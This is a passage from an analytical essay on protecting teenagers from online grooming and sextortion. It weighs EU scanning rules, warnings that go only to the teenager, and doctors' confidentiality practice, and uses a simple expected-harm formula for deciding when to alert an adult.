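The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have gone much further by obliging companies to detect abuse. Rudl (2026) recalls in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that it included scanning on the user's device to get round encryption, a measure that both the Parliament and the governments later rejected. By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed on much of the rest. Companies that find a risk of abuse on their services would have to reduce it, and a new EU centre would handle their reports. Encrypted services would have some duties too, but could not be required to decrypt messages or create access to them.

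Scanning is the main issue still open. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control (2026)*, at least nine governments want companies to be free to scan for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary say they won't give up scanning for grooming. The Parliament wants to limit scanning to known images and specific users, with approval in advance.

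Child protection groups support the wider scope. A coalition of children's rights advocates, quoted by the children's network Eurochild, wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of sexual abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Teenagers themselves have a strong interest in matching. A girl whose picture is already circulating has good reason to want software to block further copies, and matching can do that without interpreting anything she writes.

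But matching known images could not help Dana, because the picture Kit is asking for doesn't exist yet. Under the Parliament's position, a company couldn't scan his messages for grooming, even with a judge's approval. Child protection groups are right that this would rule out detection at the stage when it can prevent the most harm.

Privacy advocates object to searching everyone to find a few offenders. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter urging the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) quotes the German Bar Association's president, who argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He has a point, since the teenagers whose messages are scanned haven't volunteered.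 Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

They too can appeal to teenagers' interests, and the temporary law's preamble supports them. It describes encryption as an important protection for users' messages, including children's, and warns that criminals could exploit any weakening of it. It also describes confidentiality as necessary for victims to communicate securely with an adult they trust. A boy whose stepfather abuses him may be able to tell his aunt only by message, and he may not tell her if he thinks a company is reading.

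#### Pictures between teenagers

The two sides' arguments conflict most directly over pictures that teenagers willingly send each other. Suppose a 16-year-old girl sends a nude picture to her 17-year-old boyfriend in an unencrypted chat. Software that matches known images won't flag it, but software that looks for new abuse images may well do so, because the picture shows a naked minor.

An employee must then confirm the flag before the company can report it. Human review usually reduces the harm of a false alarm, but here it causes much of it, because a stranger looks at the girl's picture. The employee can tell that she is probably under 18 but not that she wanted to send the picture, and may not know how old her boyfriend is. If the employee reports it, the police may investigate the girl, her boyfriend or both for a crime against children.

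Whether the teenagers have committed an offence depends on where they live. EU law lets each country decide whether to punish young people above the age of consent for consensual pictures they make and keep for private use. The temporary law also leaves this to national policy, and recognises that some consensual activity is part of normal sexual development. That recognition is welcome, but an employee in another country can't use it to decide what to do with a picture.

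Child protection groups could fairly reply that a picture sent under blackmail may look exactly like one sent willingly. A rule against reporting any picture between teenagers would leave blackmail victims without help, including girls whose boyfriends are blackmailing them. Because the picture alone can't show whether the sender was blackmailed, a company should look for other evidence, such as threats in the surrounding messages or an adult at the other end, before it reports anyone. Reading more of the conversation further invades the teenagers' privacy, but it does less harm than a police investigation of two teenagers who have done nothing wrong.

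#### Where the negotiations stand

Reuter reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked on 1 December 2026. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. The negotiators are also discussing a package that would extend voluntary scanning and add broader detection orders, which oblige a company to scan. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, calls this proposal ridiculous. He argues that the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures, so adding further measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise.

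The ambassadors met on 2 December. The negotiators still disagree on the main points but hope to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law continues until April 2028.

### When the company can't read the messages

End-to-end encryption limits a company to running detection on the phone, waiting for a user to report a message, or looking at information other than content. Roblox does not encrypt its chats this way (TechBriefly, 2025), and Instagram no longer does either. This makes detection easier, but it may also let a dishonest employee, a hacker or a government with a court order read what teenagers write.

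A company can learn a good deal about risky contact without reading any messages. For example, it may know that an adult has sent friend requests to 40 girls aged 13 to 15 in a week, that none of them shares a friend with him, and that most refused. Few innocent explanations fit that pattern.

But a suspicious pattern is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a service has a million adult users, of whom 200 are groomers. Suppose 60% of the groomers, but only 0.05% of the other adults, send many requests to teenagers they don't know (all figures are invented). If the company flagged everyone who did this, it would flag 120 groomers and about 500 other people, perhaps including football coaches, youth workers and people selling concert tickets. Only about 19% of the people flagged would be groomers. That is accurate enough to justify temporarily limiting their messages to teenagers, but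 not reporting them to the police.

These signals also miss patient offenders. If Kit writes to one girl at a time and has registered as 17, he sends no burst of requests and his account shows no suspicious age gap. Roblox looks for people who don't play like others of the age on their account and may ask them to complete another check, which could catch him if he plays like an adult. An offender who is the teenager's relative, teacher or boyfriend is even harder to find, because teenagers have ordinary reasons to write to all of these people.

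Detection that doesn't read messages can still intrude on privacy. A record of whom a teenager messages, and when, may reveal a relationship they have told nobody about. EU law protects such records as well as the messages themselves, and the temporary exemption from that protection doesn't cover encrypted conversations. On a plain reading, a company can't rely on the exemption to search the contact records of encrypted chats for groomers, though it may still be able to look at friend requests and public profiles.

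WhatsApp could not tell from any of these signals that Kit had asked Dana for a picture. His messages are readable on her phone, so she could report them to the company, but she would first have to recognise that something was wrong.

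## What happens when only the teenager is warned?

WhatsApp can't detect that Kit has asked Dana for a picture, but software on Dana's phone could. If it warned only her, nobody else would learn anything about her unless she told them. This use of detection intrudes least on her privacy, but it also relies on her the most, because nothing else happens if she ignores the warning.

### Learning to cope

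Pamela Wisniewski and her colleagues, who did much of the research on parental control apps, think detection should serve teenagers first. In *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety*, Park, Akter and colleagues (2025) argue that adolescents have to become independent of their parents, but without guidance they handle online risks less well than adults do. In their view, parental controls restrict the teenager, which reduces her privacy and damages trust in the family. She also learns little from them, so she is no better prepared when the controls are removed. Wisniewski's group wants software to guide her instead, until she can recognise risks, respond to them and recover from them by herself, an ability the group calls resilience.

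Software that warns only the teenager would alert them before they make a mistake but leave the decision to them, and it could not step in if they ignored the warning.

The group's other argument is that parental controls can't help some teenagers. Park and colleagues point out that teenagers in foster care often have no parent who takes an active part in their online safety, and that the main American law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13. A warning sent to the teenager doesn't depend on an adult paying attention.

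The group's research shows that teenagers know things about their own lives that software may miss. In one project, 173 people aged 13 to 21 answered questions about the risks they had faced and marked the unsafe conversations in their Instagram messages. Those who reported the most self-harm offline had more unsafe sexual conversations. But the conversations they marked contained no self-harm content, so software searching them for self-harm would have found nothing. Still, a teenager who knows she is in trouble may not know how to get out of it.

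Better evidence that teenagers can learn to cope comes from outside the group. In *A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents* (2022), Esther Calvete and colleagues randomly assigned 856 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 17 to a one-hour session on grooming or to a session on something else. Over the next six months, those taught about grooming reported fewer sexual interactions with adults online. Pupils taught that such contact is dangerous may be less willing to admit to it, so the true effect may be smaller. A classroom lesson also differs from a warning in the middle of a chat, but the trial suggests that information alone can protect some teenagers.

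*Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) discloses that Wisniewski is an expert witness for plaintiffs suing some of the social media platforms. That may give her a reason to stress what the platforms do badly, but it has little bearing on whether a warning should go to a teenager or to a parent.

### A dashboard for the teenager

The group has built MOSafely as an example of what it wants. Twenty teenagers helped set its basic requirements, and a board of seven, aged 15 to 17, advised on its features and safety rules for over a year.

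Suppose Kit had written to Dana on Instagram. To use MOSafely, she would ask Instagram for a copy of her data and then upload the file to the MOSafely website. Software would check her conversations for sexual solicitation, cyberbullying and risky images. It would also predict whether each person was a stranger, a friend, a partner or a relative. She would then see cards showing the number of risky conversations by type of risk and by relationship.

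Dana could open a conversation to see which messages the software had flagged. If she disagreed, she could click a button marked "Report Wrong Assessment", choose the correct type of risk and add an explanation. She could also correct the software's guess about the relationship. The system would use her corrections to improve its later assessments.

This feature is both the most attractive part of the design and the riskiest. Dana knows best how a message made her feel, but she can't tell whether Kit is really 17. If she labels him a friend and marks his messages as safe, she loses a warning she needed, and her labels train the software to treat similar messages as harmless. A better design would accept her word about her own feelings but keep showing her facts about the other person. For example, it could remind her that Kit asked whether her parents look at her phone just before he asked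 for pictures.

MOSafely also can't interrupt a conversation, because it works from an old copy of Dana's messages. She would have to be curious or worried enough to export them, and she has no reason to be if she trusts Kit. The dashboard is better suited to reviewing past messages. For instance, a teenager might notice that nearly all her unpleasant messages came from strangers and change her settings.

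### What 33 experts doubted

Before giving the MOSafely dashboard to teenagers, Ma and colleagues interviewed 33 adults who work on young people's online safety or build technology that young people use. They averaged about 20 years' experience and included researchers, teachers, therapists and technology company owners. Each watched a video demonstration that used invented data. No teenager tested the dashboard in this study, and the experts didn't try it on real messages. The interviews can therefore show where the tool might fail, but not whether it would protect anyone.

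The experts liked the clear layout and that teenagers could correct the software. They disliked how slow it was to export messages, and some didn't understand the percentages on the screen. The researchers grouped the experts' deeper doubts into five tensions.

Objective definitions of risk can conflict with the way teenagers live and talk. A researcher in adolescent health wanted messages to show where the sender was, because a teenager might be shocked to learn that the sender was in California. Others stressed that meaning depends on context. One business owner worried that teenagers would dismiss real danger by reclassifying bullying as a friend's teasing.

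A warning may also inform teenagers of a risk without helping them deal with it. A law enforcement expert asked what the next step was once the dashboard had found a risk, and there was no good answer. Some experts suggested short tutorials, while others wanted warnings that appear before a teenager opens a message from a stranger.

The tool also needs very private data, which teenagers may not want to hand over. A youth advocate thought teenagers in the most dangerous situations might be the least willing, because they know what is in their messages and aren't ready to share it. Several experts added that the people who wrote to the teenager hadn't agreed to share their messages.

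Many experts thought a non-profit organisation would be the most trustworthy owner of the tool, but they didn't see who would fund it. Teenagers won't pay, and if schools or parents pay, the tool will mostly reach richer families.

The most damaging doubt was whether teenagers would use the dashboard. Several experts thought teenagers lacked the motivation to do safety chores. An education administrator believed that no amount of money would overcome their fear of looking like a geek, and described a 14-year-old stepdaughter who gets round every safeguard at home. One researcher suggested that parents could make the tool a condition of joining social media. That might increase its use, but it would defeat the purpose, because a father who can make Dana run the dashboard can also make her show him the cards.

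These experts are adults guessing about teenagers, and they may be too pessimistic. But people, probably including teenagers, rarely do tedious things to prevent harms they don't expect. Ma and colleagues propose making the task more social, for instance by telling users that 50 of their peers flagged similar scams this week. A tool that needed no effort would probably do much better.

The law creates a further problem for any tool that collects messages on a server. For *A Stakeholders' Analysis of the Sociotechnical Approaches for Protecting Youth Online*, Caddle, Park and Wisniewski (2024) interviewed 38 people who work in this field. Some developers said they avoided teenagers' data because of duties such as reporting illegal images. One, who worked only with data from people aged 19 and over, called managing adolescents' data "terrifying". If Dana uploaded a chat containing a nude picture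 of herself, the service's operators might have to report it. They can't promise that only she will see the result unless the software runs on her own device.

### Apple's warnings about nude pictures

Apple's Communication Safety runs on the device and is on by default for users under 18, so they don't have to export anything or worry about seeming geeky for using it. Apple originally planned to alert a second person as well.

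In August 2021, Apple announced that its Messages app would warn children about sexually explicit pictures. If a child under 13 viewed or sent one despite the warning, the phone would notify parents who had switched this feature on. Users aged 13 to 17 would see only the warning, as EFF, an American digital rights group, explained at the time. The objections to Apple's plan nevertheless apply to teenagers too.

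*Explaining Communication Safety* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that more than 90 organisations wrote to Apple that month. They warned that the adult who controlled the family's account might be abusive, and that LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. EFF imagined a ten-year-old who photographs bruises under her clothes, left by a parent. If the software mistook the photo for a nude, it could alert the person who had hurt her.

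Apple dropped the parental notice before it launched the feature in December 2021. It kept the warning and gave children of every age the option to message someone they trust. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said it had heard that the parental notice could put a child at risk in some situations. Gruber (2021), who writes about Apple, attributed the change to possible violence or abuse by a parent and thought the new version was a good middle ground.

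MacRumors describes an early version of the warning, which said that nude photos can be "used to hurt you" and that the person in the picture might not want others to see it. In the current version, a teenager must confirm that she still wants to view or send the picture, and the phone reminds her that she doesn't have to.

TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) contrasts the current system, in which a child under 13 may need a parent's passcode to view a picture, with the 2021 plan, in which the phone would have notified the parents. Now the child either gives up on the picture or asks an adult, so the parents don't find out without her knowledge.

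Apple has since added a way for children to report the sender to the company when the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call. Apple reviews the picture and may act against the sender's account or pass the report to the police. Rijo notes that the version Apple first tested, in Australia in 2024, also sent Apple the messages just before and after the picture. EFF had argued for better reporting tools in 2021, partly because children given the choice overwhelmingly preferred them to telling a caregiver. If Kit sent Dana a nude picture, she could ask an adult stranger at Apple to deal with him without telling her father.

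The feature suits the problem of hot judgement well because it interrupts the risky act. Its false alarms, such as TidBITS's example of children in swimsuits at a pool, also do little harm. EFF thought even these could be harmful, since a young woman might feel judged when her phone treats a swimsuit photo as explicit. That is a fair reason to word the warning neutrally, but not much of a reason to give it up. Apple now refers to nudity rather than to sexual images.

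Communication Safety has more serious limits. It would miss Dana's three weeks of friendly chat with Kit, which contained no pictures. Parents can also turn it off, so a teenager may lose a warning that was meant for her alone. And nobody knows how often it works, because the privacy that makes it attractive also prevents Apple from counting how many teenagers turn back. Apple could, however, ask volunteers to share their results for a study.

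### Do warnings change what teenagers do?

Designers call this kind of prompt a nudge, meaning something that steers people's choices without taking any away. In *Strike at the Root*, Agha, Badillo-Urquiola and Wisniewski (2023) asked teenagers to design their own nudges. One warned of inappropriate messages from a stranger and let the user continue, leave the chat or block the sender. Another covered explicit content until the user chose to look at it.

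Such warnings are hard to test because researchers must not expose teenagers to real groomers. A simulation avoids this, but it has to be convincing. Agha, Park and colleagues asked teenagers how to build one. The teenagers wanted the dangerous characters to be subtle and tricky, and they accepted some deception if the researchers were otherwise open about the study.

Agha (2024), in *Co-Designing and Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Nudges with Teens*, then tested nudges on a simulated social media site. She used a Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does some of the work that participants attribute to the software. The teenagers found the nudges most useful in high-risk situations, such as exposure to explicit content, and thought they could learn from the nudges in the long run.

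This is encouraging, because warnings matter most in high-risk situations. But a teenager may find a warning useful and still do what it warned her against. To measure a warning's effect on behaviour, researchers need many more people than design research usually involves. Suppose 20% of teenagers in a simulation would give a stranger their address, and a warning cuts that to 10% (invented figures). With 20 teenagers in each group, about four would give it without the warning and two with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

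Experiments on people who send hurtful messages show how far intentions and behaviour can differ. For a science fair project in 2014, the American schoolgirl Trisha Prabhu showed teenagers hurtful messages and asked whether they would post them. They were willing about 71% of the time, but less than 5% of the time after reading a warning that the message might hurt someone. However, no real person was going to read the messages, and the teenagers could probably tell which answer she hoped for.

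Twitter later tested a similar prompt on real users in a large randomised trial, described by Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). When the software flagged a draft as offensive, the prompt asked the user to reconsider it. Users cancelled 9% of these drafts, revised 22% and sent the rest unchanged. They posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who got no prompt. The trial wasn't limited to teenagers, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but it is a much better guide to what a prompt does when someone is actually angry. A 6% reduction is small, but the prompt costs almost nothing and nobody has to report anyone.

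Recent research on warnings has similar limits. Stanford University (2026) reports an online experiment in which about 1,000 teenagers and young adults rated health warnings about social media. They rated warnings about mental health, including depression and anxiety, as more effective than warnings on other topics. But these ratings don't show whether the warnings would lead them to use social media less.

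*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings during people's conversations with AI systems. In most of the recorded interactions, users continued without explicitly responding to the warning, although participants said they checked questionable claims more often. Users rated 80% of the warnings about overconfident answers as helpful, but only 42% of those about treating the AI as a person. The study was not specifically about teenagers, but it suggests that a lonely boy who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may resent a warning about the friendship much more than one about a wrong date.

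Teenagers in *Towards Enforcing Good Digital Citizenship* (Obajemu, Agha and colleagues, 2024) said nudges could be easy to ignore, disruptive and badly timed. They also feared that a nudge could make the danger worse. That fear is reasonable, because if Kit already has a picture and Dana blocks him when her phone suggests it, he may send the picture to her classmates.

Some warnings can come earlier and don't require software to read messages. Bhatia and Luria recommend telling teenagers when a message comes from someone they have never spoken to or have no friends in common with, because young people already use such clues to judge strangers. This warning would have reached Dana on the first day, before she had any reason to like Kit. But she presumably knew he was a stranger, as most people in an online game are, and she would have forgotten the warning by the time she needed it.

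### When the teenager can't act on a warning

The main objection to warning only the teenager is that those in the worst danger may be the least able to respond. A girl being groomed may trust the groomer more than the software. A boy being blackmailed may be too frightened to think clearly, and a suicidal teenager may not want to be safe. Respecting these teenagers' choices could mean leaving them to face the danger alone.

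Dana's main problem is that she lacks information. A warning can help, but only if she believes it. Kit has been kind to her for three weeks, so she may doubt a message saying that this conversation "may be unsafe", and he can tell her that the app flags everyone. If most of her earlier warnings were false alarms, that will sound plausible. A more specific warning would be harder to dismiss. It could explain that adults who target teenagers often ask whether parents check the phone and then ask for pictures, and show her the two messages in which Kit did this.

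A boy facing blackmail already knows he is in danger, so the warning should focus on what to do next. It could tell him not to pay or send more pictures, and to save the threats as evidence. It could also say that the blackmailer has committed the crime, not him, and direct him to Take It Down, a free NCMEC service. His phone makes a digital fingerprint of the picture, which participating companies use to find and remove copies, so he doesn't have to show the picture to anyone.

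A suicidal teenager usually knows she is suicidal, and probably knows helplines exist. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested what else might help. They studied users of Koko, an emotional support app, who had written posts that software flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Many said they just wanted to chat, or that their thoughts were too intense. The researchers gave some users a short automated exchange that addressed these kinds of reasons. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exchange was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services.

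This is some of the best evidence for warning only the person at risk, because software flagged real people in distress, told nobody else, and still got more of them to seek help. But not all the users were teenagers. Only 41% answered the follow-up, and those worst off may have been the least likely to reply. Even with the exchange, many people in crisis did not use the services.

#### Graded help

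Supporters of the teenager-first view reply that a warning needn't be the only help. Ma and colleagues propose matching the response to the danger. The software might respond to a minor risk with a question that makes the teenager pause, and to a severe one with a direct link to a crisis line or the platform's reporting tool. Teenagers would choose in advance which kinds of support they wanted, so that the software could help without intruding.

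A warning has to offer help that is easy to use when a teenager is distressed. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined seven privacy and safety tasks on four social media platforms and found that the settings often appear to give users control, but that manipulative design makes them hard to use. A warning that tells a frightened 14-year-old to look for the reporting page in her settings is likely to fail. It should include buttons that let her block the sender, report him or call a helpline.

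One of those buttons could contact an adult Dana has already chosen. When she sets up her phone, she could be asked to name someone she would want to talk to if something went wrong online, such as her aunt. When Kit asks for the picture, Dana could press the button to send her aunt a short message that Dana had approved months earlier, such as "Can you ring me? Something's happened online." She wouldn't have to decide whom to tell or find the words while she was upset, and the message wouldn't reveal what Kit had written.

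This uses teenagers' calm judgement to protect them from their heated judgement. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his sailors to tie him to the mast before they reach the Sirens, because he knows the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. An arrangement that Dana makes in September could help her in the same way in March, and it respects her autonomy far more than an alert her father set up without asking her.

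The trial in which suicidal teenagers named trusted adults gives this idea some support. But those adults had training and regular support, which an aunt who gets an unexpected text has not had. A phone company could at least ask her beforehand whether she is willing, and send her advice about listening and not taking the phone away.

Teenagers may also choose the wrong adult. A girl whose sports coach is grooming her may well name the coach. Requiring parents' approval, as the trial did, would catch some of these choices but would also let an abusive parent veto an aunt who might help. It would be safer to ask for two adults who don't live together, and always to offer a helpline or a school counsellor as well. Some teenagers will name nobody, because they have nobody or because the question bores them when they are setting up a new phone, so the phone should ask again from time to time.

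Even a well-chosen adult can't help if Dana never presses the button. She could agree in advance that, in the most serious cases, her phone should message her aunt without checking with her again. She would still choose who found out, but she would no longer control exactly when. Many teenagers wouldn't agree to that, though, and a girl who had fallen in love with Kit might cancel it as soon as he asked her to.

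## When should an adult be told without the teenager's agreement?

If Dana cancels the arrangement with her aunt and keeps writing to Kit, somebody has to decide whether to tell an adult without her agreement. Doctors have faced this problem for decades, because teenagers tell them about sex, drugs and suicidal thoughts and often ask them to keep what they say secret.

### What doctors promise

The usual answer in adolescent medicine is conditional confidentiality. The doctor promises not to share what a patient says unless the patient or someone else is in serious danger or the law requires a report. The doctor explains these exceptions before discussing anything sensitive.

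Parents can still be involved. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) defends teenagers' confidential conversations with their doctors, but also wants doctors to encourage teenagers to lean on their parents. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, says in its guidance *0–18 years* that they owe children the same duty of confidentiality as adults. It adds that young people are usually happy for a doctor to talk to their parents, so a doctor can often avoid the conflict by asking the young person first.

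Doctors promise teenagers confidentiality partly because some would otherwise avoid care. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 high-school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) tested whether promising confidentiality makes teenagers more willing to confide in a doctor. Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that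 doctor.

Among pupils who were promised confidentiality, either completely or with exceptions, 46.5% were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises also raised the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. But fewer pupils would have gone back to the doctor after the promise with exceptions (62%) than after the complete one (72%).

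The conditional promise still did better than saying nothing about confidentiality, by 62% to 53%, although by a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13. The trial gives good evidence for promising some confidentiality, but weaker evidence for the conditional promise, which is the one doctors can honestly make. A doctor who promised complete confidentiality might attract more patients, but would have to break the promise if a patient planned suicide. The pupils were also only imagining a visit, and more than half would have kept quiet whatever the doctor said.

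Later research suggests that vague exceptions do harm too. In *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, teenagers said that not knowing what doctors had to tell parents made them hold back when asked about suicide. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people with mental disorders, found that these patients tend to know confidentiality has limits but not which subjects the limits cover. It cites research in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

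### Competent to decide what?

English law has a test for when a child can make a decision without her parents. *Gillick competency and Fraser guidelines*, from the British child protection charity NSPCC, traces it to a case Victoria Gillick brought in 1982 to stop doctors from giving girls under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without parental consent. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost in the House of Lords in 1985. Lord Scarman, one of the judges, wrote that "parental right yields to the child's right to make his own decisions" once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to decide the matter.

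To assess Gillick competence, a professional considers whether the child understands the choice, its risks and the alternatives, and whether she can explain her reasoning. There is no fixed list of questions. Her consent doesn't count if someone is pressuring her. The same child may be competent to make one decision but not another, because some decisions are harder and stress can impair anyone's judgement.

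The test has limits. Doctors or courts can overrule a young person who refuses treatment and may die without it. Professionals must also pass on child protection concerns to the relevant agencies, even if the child asks them not to.

The judges had medical treatment in mind, so Gillick competence doesn't give a teenager a legal right to stop an alert from an app. But it is a useful moral guide, because it asks about a particular decision rather than about maturity in general. A 15-year-old who has told a friend that she is attracted to girls probably understands better than anyone what would happen if her father found out, so she is competent to decide whether he should know. Dana may be just as clever and mature, but she can't make a competent decision about Kit, because she doesn't know who he is. A boy who keeps paying a blackmailer understands his situation, but he is acting under extreme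 pressure. The girl's wish for secrecy therefore deserves much more weight than Dana's or the boy's.

### What software can't do

A doctor has usually met the teenager and can see whether she is frightened or joking, while a reviewer at a software company may have only a few lines of text and no idea what her family is like.

A doctor can also explain the limits of confidentiality first, so that the patient can decide what to say. Someone who writes to a friend hasn't decided to tell a company anything. She may have clicked on a notice two years ago, but that isn't the same as discussing confidentiality with a doctor.

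Most importantly, a doctor can ask for the teenager's consent before sharing information. The GMC's *Protecting children and young people* tells doctors to do so, and to explain what they would share, with whom and why. They need not ask if asking or the delay would increase the danger, or if they have already decided that they must disclose. If they share without consent, they should normally explain to the teenager afterwards what they did. Most alerts to parents involve none of these steps.

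The comparison with doctors is closer for chatbots, since the teenager is writing to the system that may report her. A chatbot could explain the limits of confidentiality at the start and ask her what she meant. But it still couldn't know her family as a good doctor might.

It may still be right for software to alert an adult in some cases, because it can detect danger in teenagers who would never go to a doctor. But a doctor's authority to break a confidence doesn't extend to a company that knows less than a doctor and skips the doctor's safeguards.

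### A rule for deciding

When a young patient objects to disclosure, the GMC tells doctors to weigh the possible consequences of not sharing against the harm that sharing might do. Simple arithmetic makes this comparison more precise.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real. Let B be the net good of telling someone if it is real, and C the harm of telling them if it isn't. On average, telling does pB of good and (1 − p)C of harm. It does more good than harm when

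p > C / (B + C)

The same calculation gave the precision an alert system needs, but here p applies to a single case, so it can reflect whatever a reviewer has learned about that case.

Suppose a stranger seems to be threatening to send a boy's nude picture to his classmates unless he pays, and the boy's parents are kind and sensible. If the threat is real, telling them could save his life. If it was a prank between friends, telling them would embarrass everyone for an evening. If the benefit of telling them about a real threat (B) is 20 and the harm of telling them about a prank (C) is 1, the threshold is 1/21, so someone should tell them if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 5%.

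Suppose a girl writes to a friend, "If my parents find out about me, I'm finished." She may be thinking of suicide, or she may only mean that her parents would be furious to learn that she is gay. They have often said that no gay child would live under their roof. If she is suicidal, telling them would do only a little good, because they might make her despair worse. If she isn't, she could lose her home because they were told. If B is 2 and C is 8, the threshold is 8/10, so the chance that she is suicidal would have to exceed 80%.

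Both sets of numbers are invented, and reasonable people would choose different ones. But the conclusion about the boy doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if a false alarm did five times as much harm as assumed, the threshold would rise only to 20%.

Changing the recipient changes B and C, even though the message stays the same:

| Suspected danger | Recipient | B | C | Tell if p is above |
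|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a stranger | Supportive parents | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Extortion by a stranger | Parents who would shame and punish him | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Possible suicide risk, and a secret about sexuality | Hostile parents | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Possible suicide risk, and a secret about sexuality | A counsellor who can keep the secret | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Passing the threshold shows only that telling a recipient is better than telling nobody, so the reviewer should also compare recipients. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the girl is suicidal. Telling her parents would do 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 unit of good on average, so it passes. But telling the counsellor would do 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 units. The reviewer should tell the counsellor, and tell the parents as well only if the counsellor can't keep her safe without them.

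For a recipient such as the violent stepfather, B is negative, and no amount of certainty can justify an alert.

A low threshold also doesn't justify sending every flag. In the earlier example, where one in 1,000 conversations was risky, only 0.8% of the detector's flags were correct, far below even the 5% threshold for a danger as serious as extortion. If reviewers judged 90% of those flags correctly, about 7% of the flags they passed on would be correct, just enough to justify telling the boy's supportive parents. Meta's choice to alert parents in doubtful cases of suicide risk makes sense if most parents are like the boy's, but not for the girl.

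#### What the rule omits

An alert may also make other teenagers less willing to talk. If the girl's friends learn what happened to her, they may stop telling anyone when they feel suicidal. This harm can occur whether or not the alert was right. Call it D, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + D) / (B + C)

If D is 2, the threshold for the boy rises from 5% to 14%. For the girl's hostile parents, it rises from 80% to 100%, so nobody should tell them. Nobody has measured D for software alerts, but Ford's trial suggests that it isn't zero, because mentioning exceptions put some pupils off a doctor who hadn't yet told anyone anything.

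The arithmetic also leaves out rights. Suppose a mother could make her son slightly happier, on balance, by reading what he writes about a girl he likes. B is slightly above zero, and the values of p and C also support reading it, but most people would still think he is entitled to refuse. A right to privacy has little point if any small benefit can override it. Doctors respect this by breaking a confidence only for serious danger, even when it might help a parent to know that a son has started vaping.

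An adult should be told without the teenager's agreement only if the danger is serious and likely enough to justify telling that particular adult, and if no less intrusive step would deal with it in time. Often the less intrusive step is to warn the teenager or remove the person threatening her.

### What the law expects

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child contains the main legal principles, and every UN member except the United States has ratified it. It prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's privacy and correspondence, but also obliges states to protect children from violence and abuse. Parents have the right to guide their children in a way that fits their evolving capacities, so the guidance should change as a child becomes more able to decide for herself.

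The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies these principles to the digital environment. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation rather than binding law. Before writing this one, the Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Some of them wanted more support online, especially if their parents were punitive or hadn't adjusted to their age.

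The Committee allows interference with a child's privacy only if the law provides for it and it serves a legitimate purpose. The interference must also use as little data as possible, be proportionate and respect the child's best interests. The Committee says digital surveillance of children shouldn't be routine, indiscriminate or secret. School software that scans every pupil's writing all day is very hard to reconcile with these limits, even if the school announces it. The Committee also says educational technology infringes children's rights when it records what a child does and shares it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent.

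The Committee sets a looser standard for parents. It says their monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities, but doesn't tell them to stop. It recognises that privacy may be vital when the parents themselves are a threat. It also warns that monitoring can prevent a child from contacting a helpline, and says children shouldn't need a parent's consent to use online counselling services. A monitoring app could follow this advice with almost no downside by never reporting that a teenager has contacted a helpline.

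The Committee wants governments to consider strictly limited ways to detect child sexual abuse, even on encrypted services. But it gives no threshold for telling an adult about a particular child, so somebody still has to weigh the danger to the child against the harm of telling.

#### The British code

The British children's code is more specific and requires that a child see an obvious sign whenever a parent is monitoring them. In the code, the ICO explains that persistent monitoring may weaken children's sense of having a private space and affect how they develop an identity. It also warns in separate guidance that a service risks breaking data protection law when children don't know about its parental controls. The code binds the company rather than the parent, so it can't require parents to have the conversation with their child that should go with the sign.

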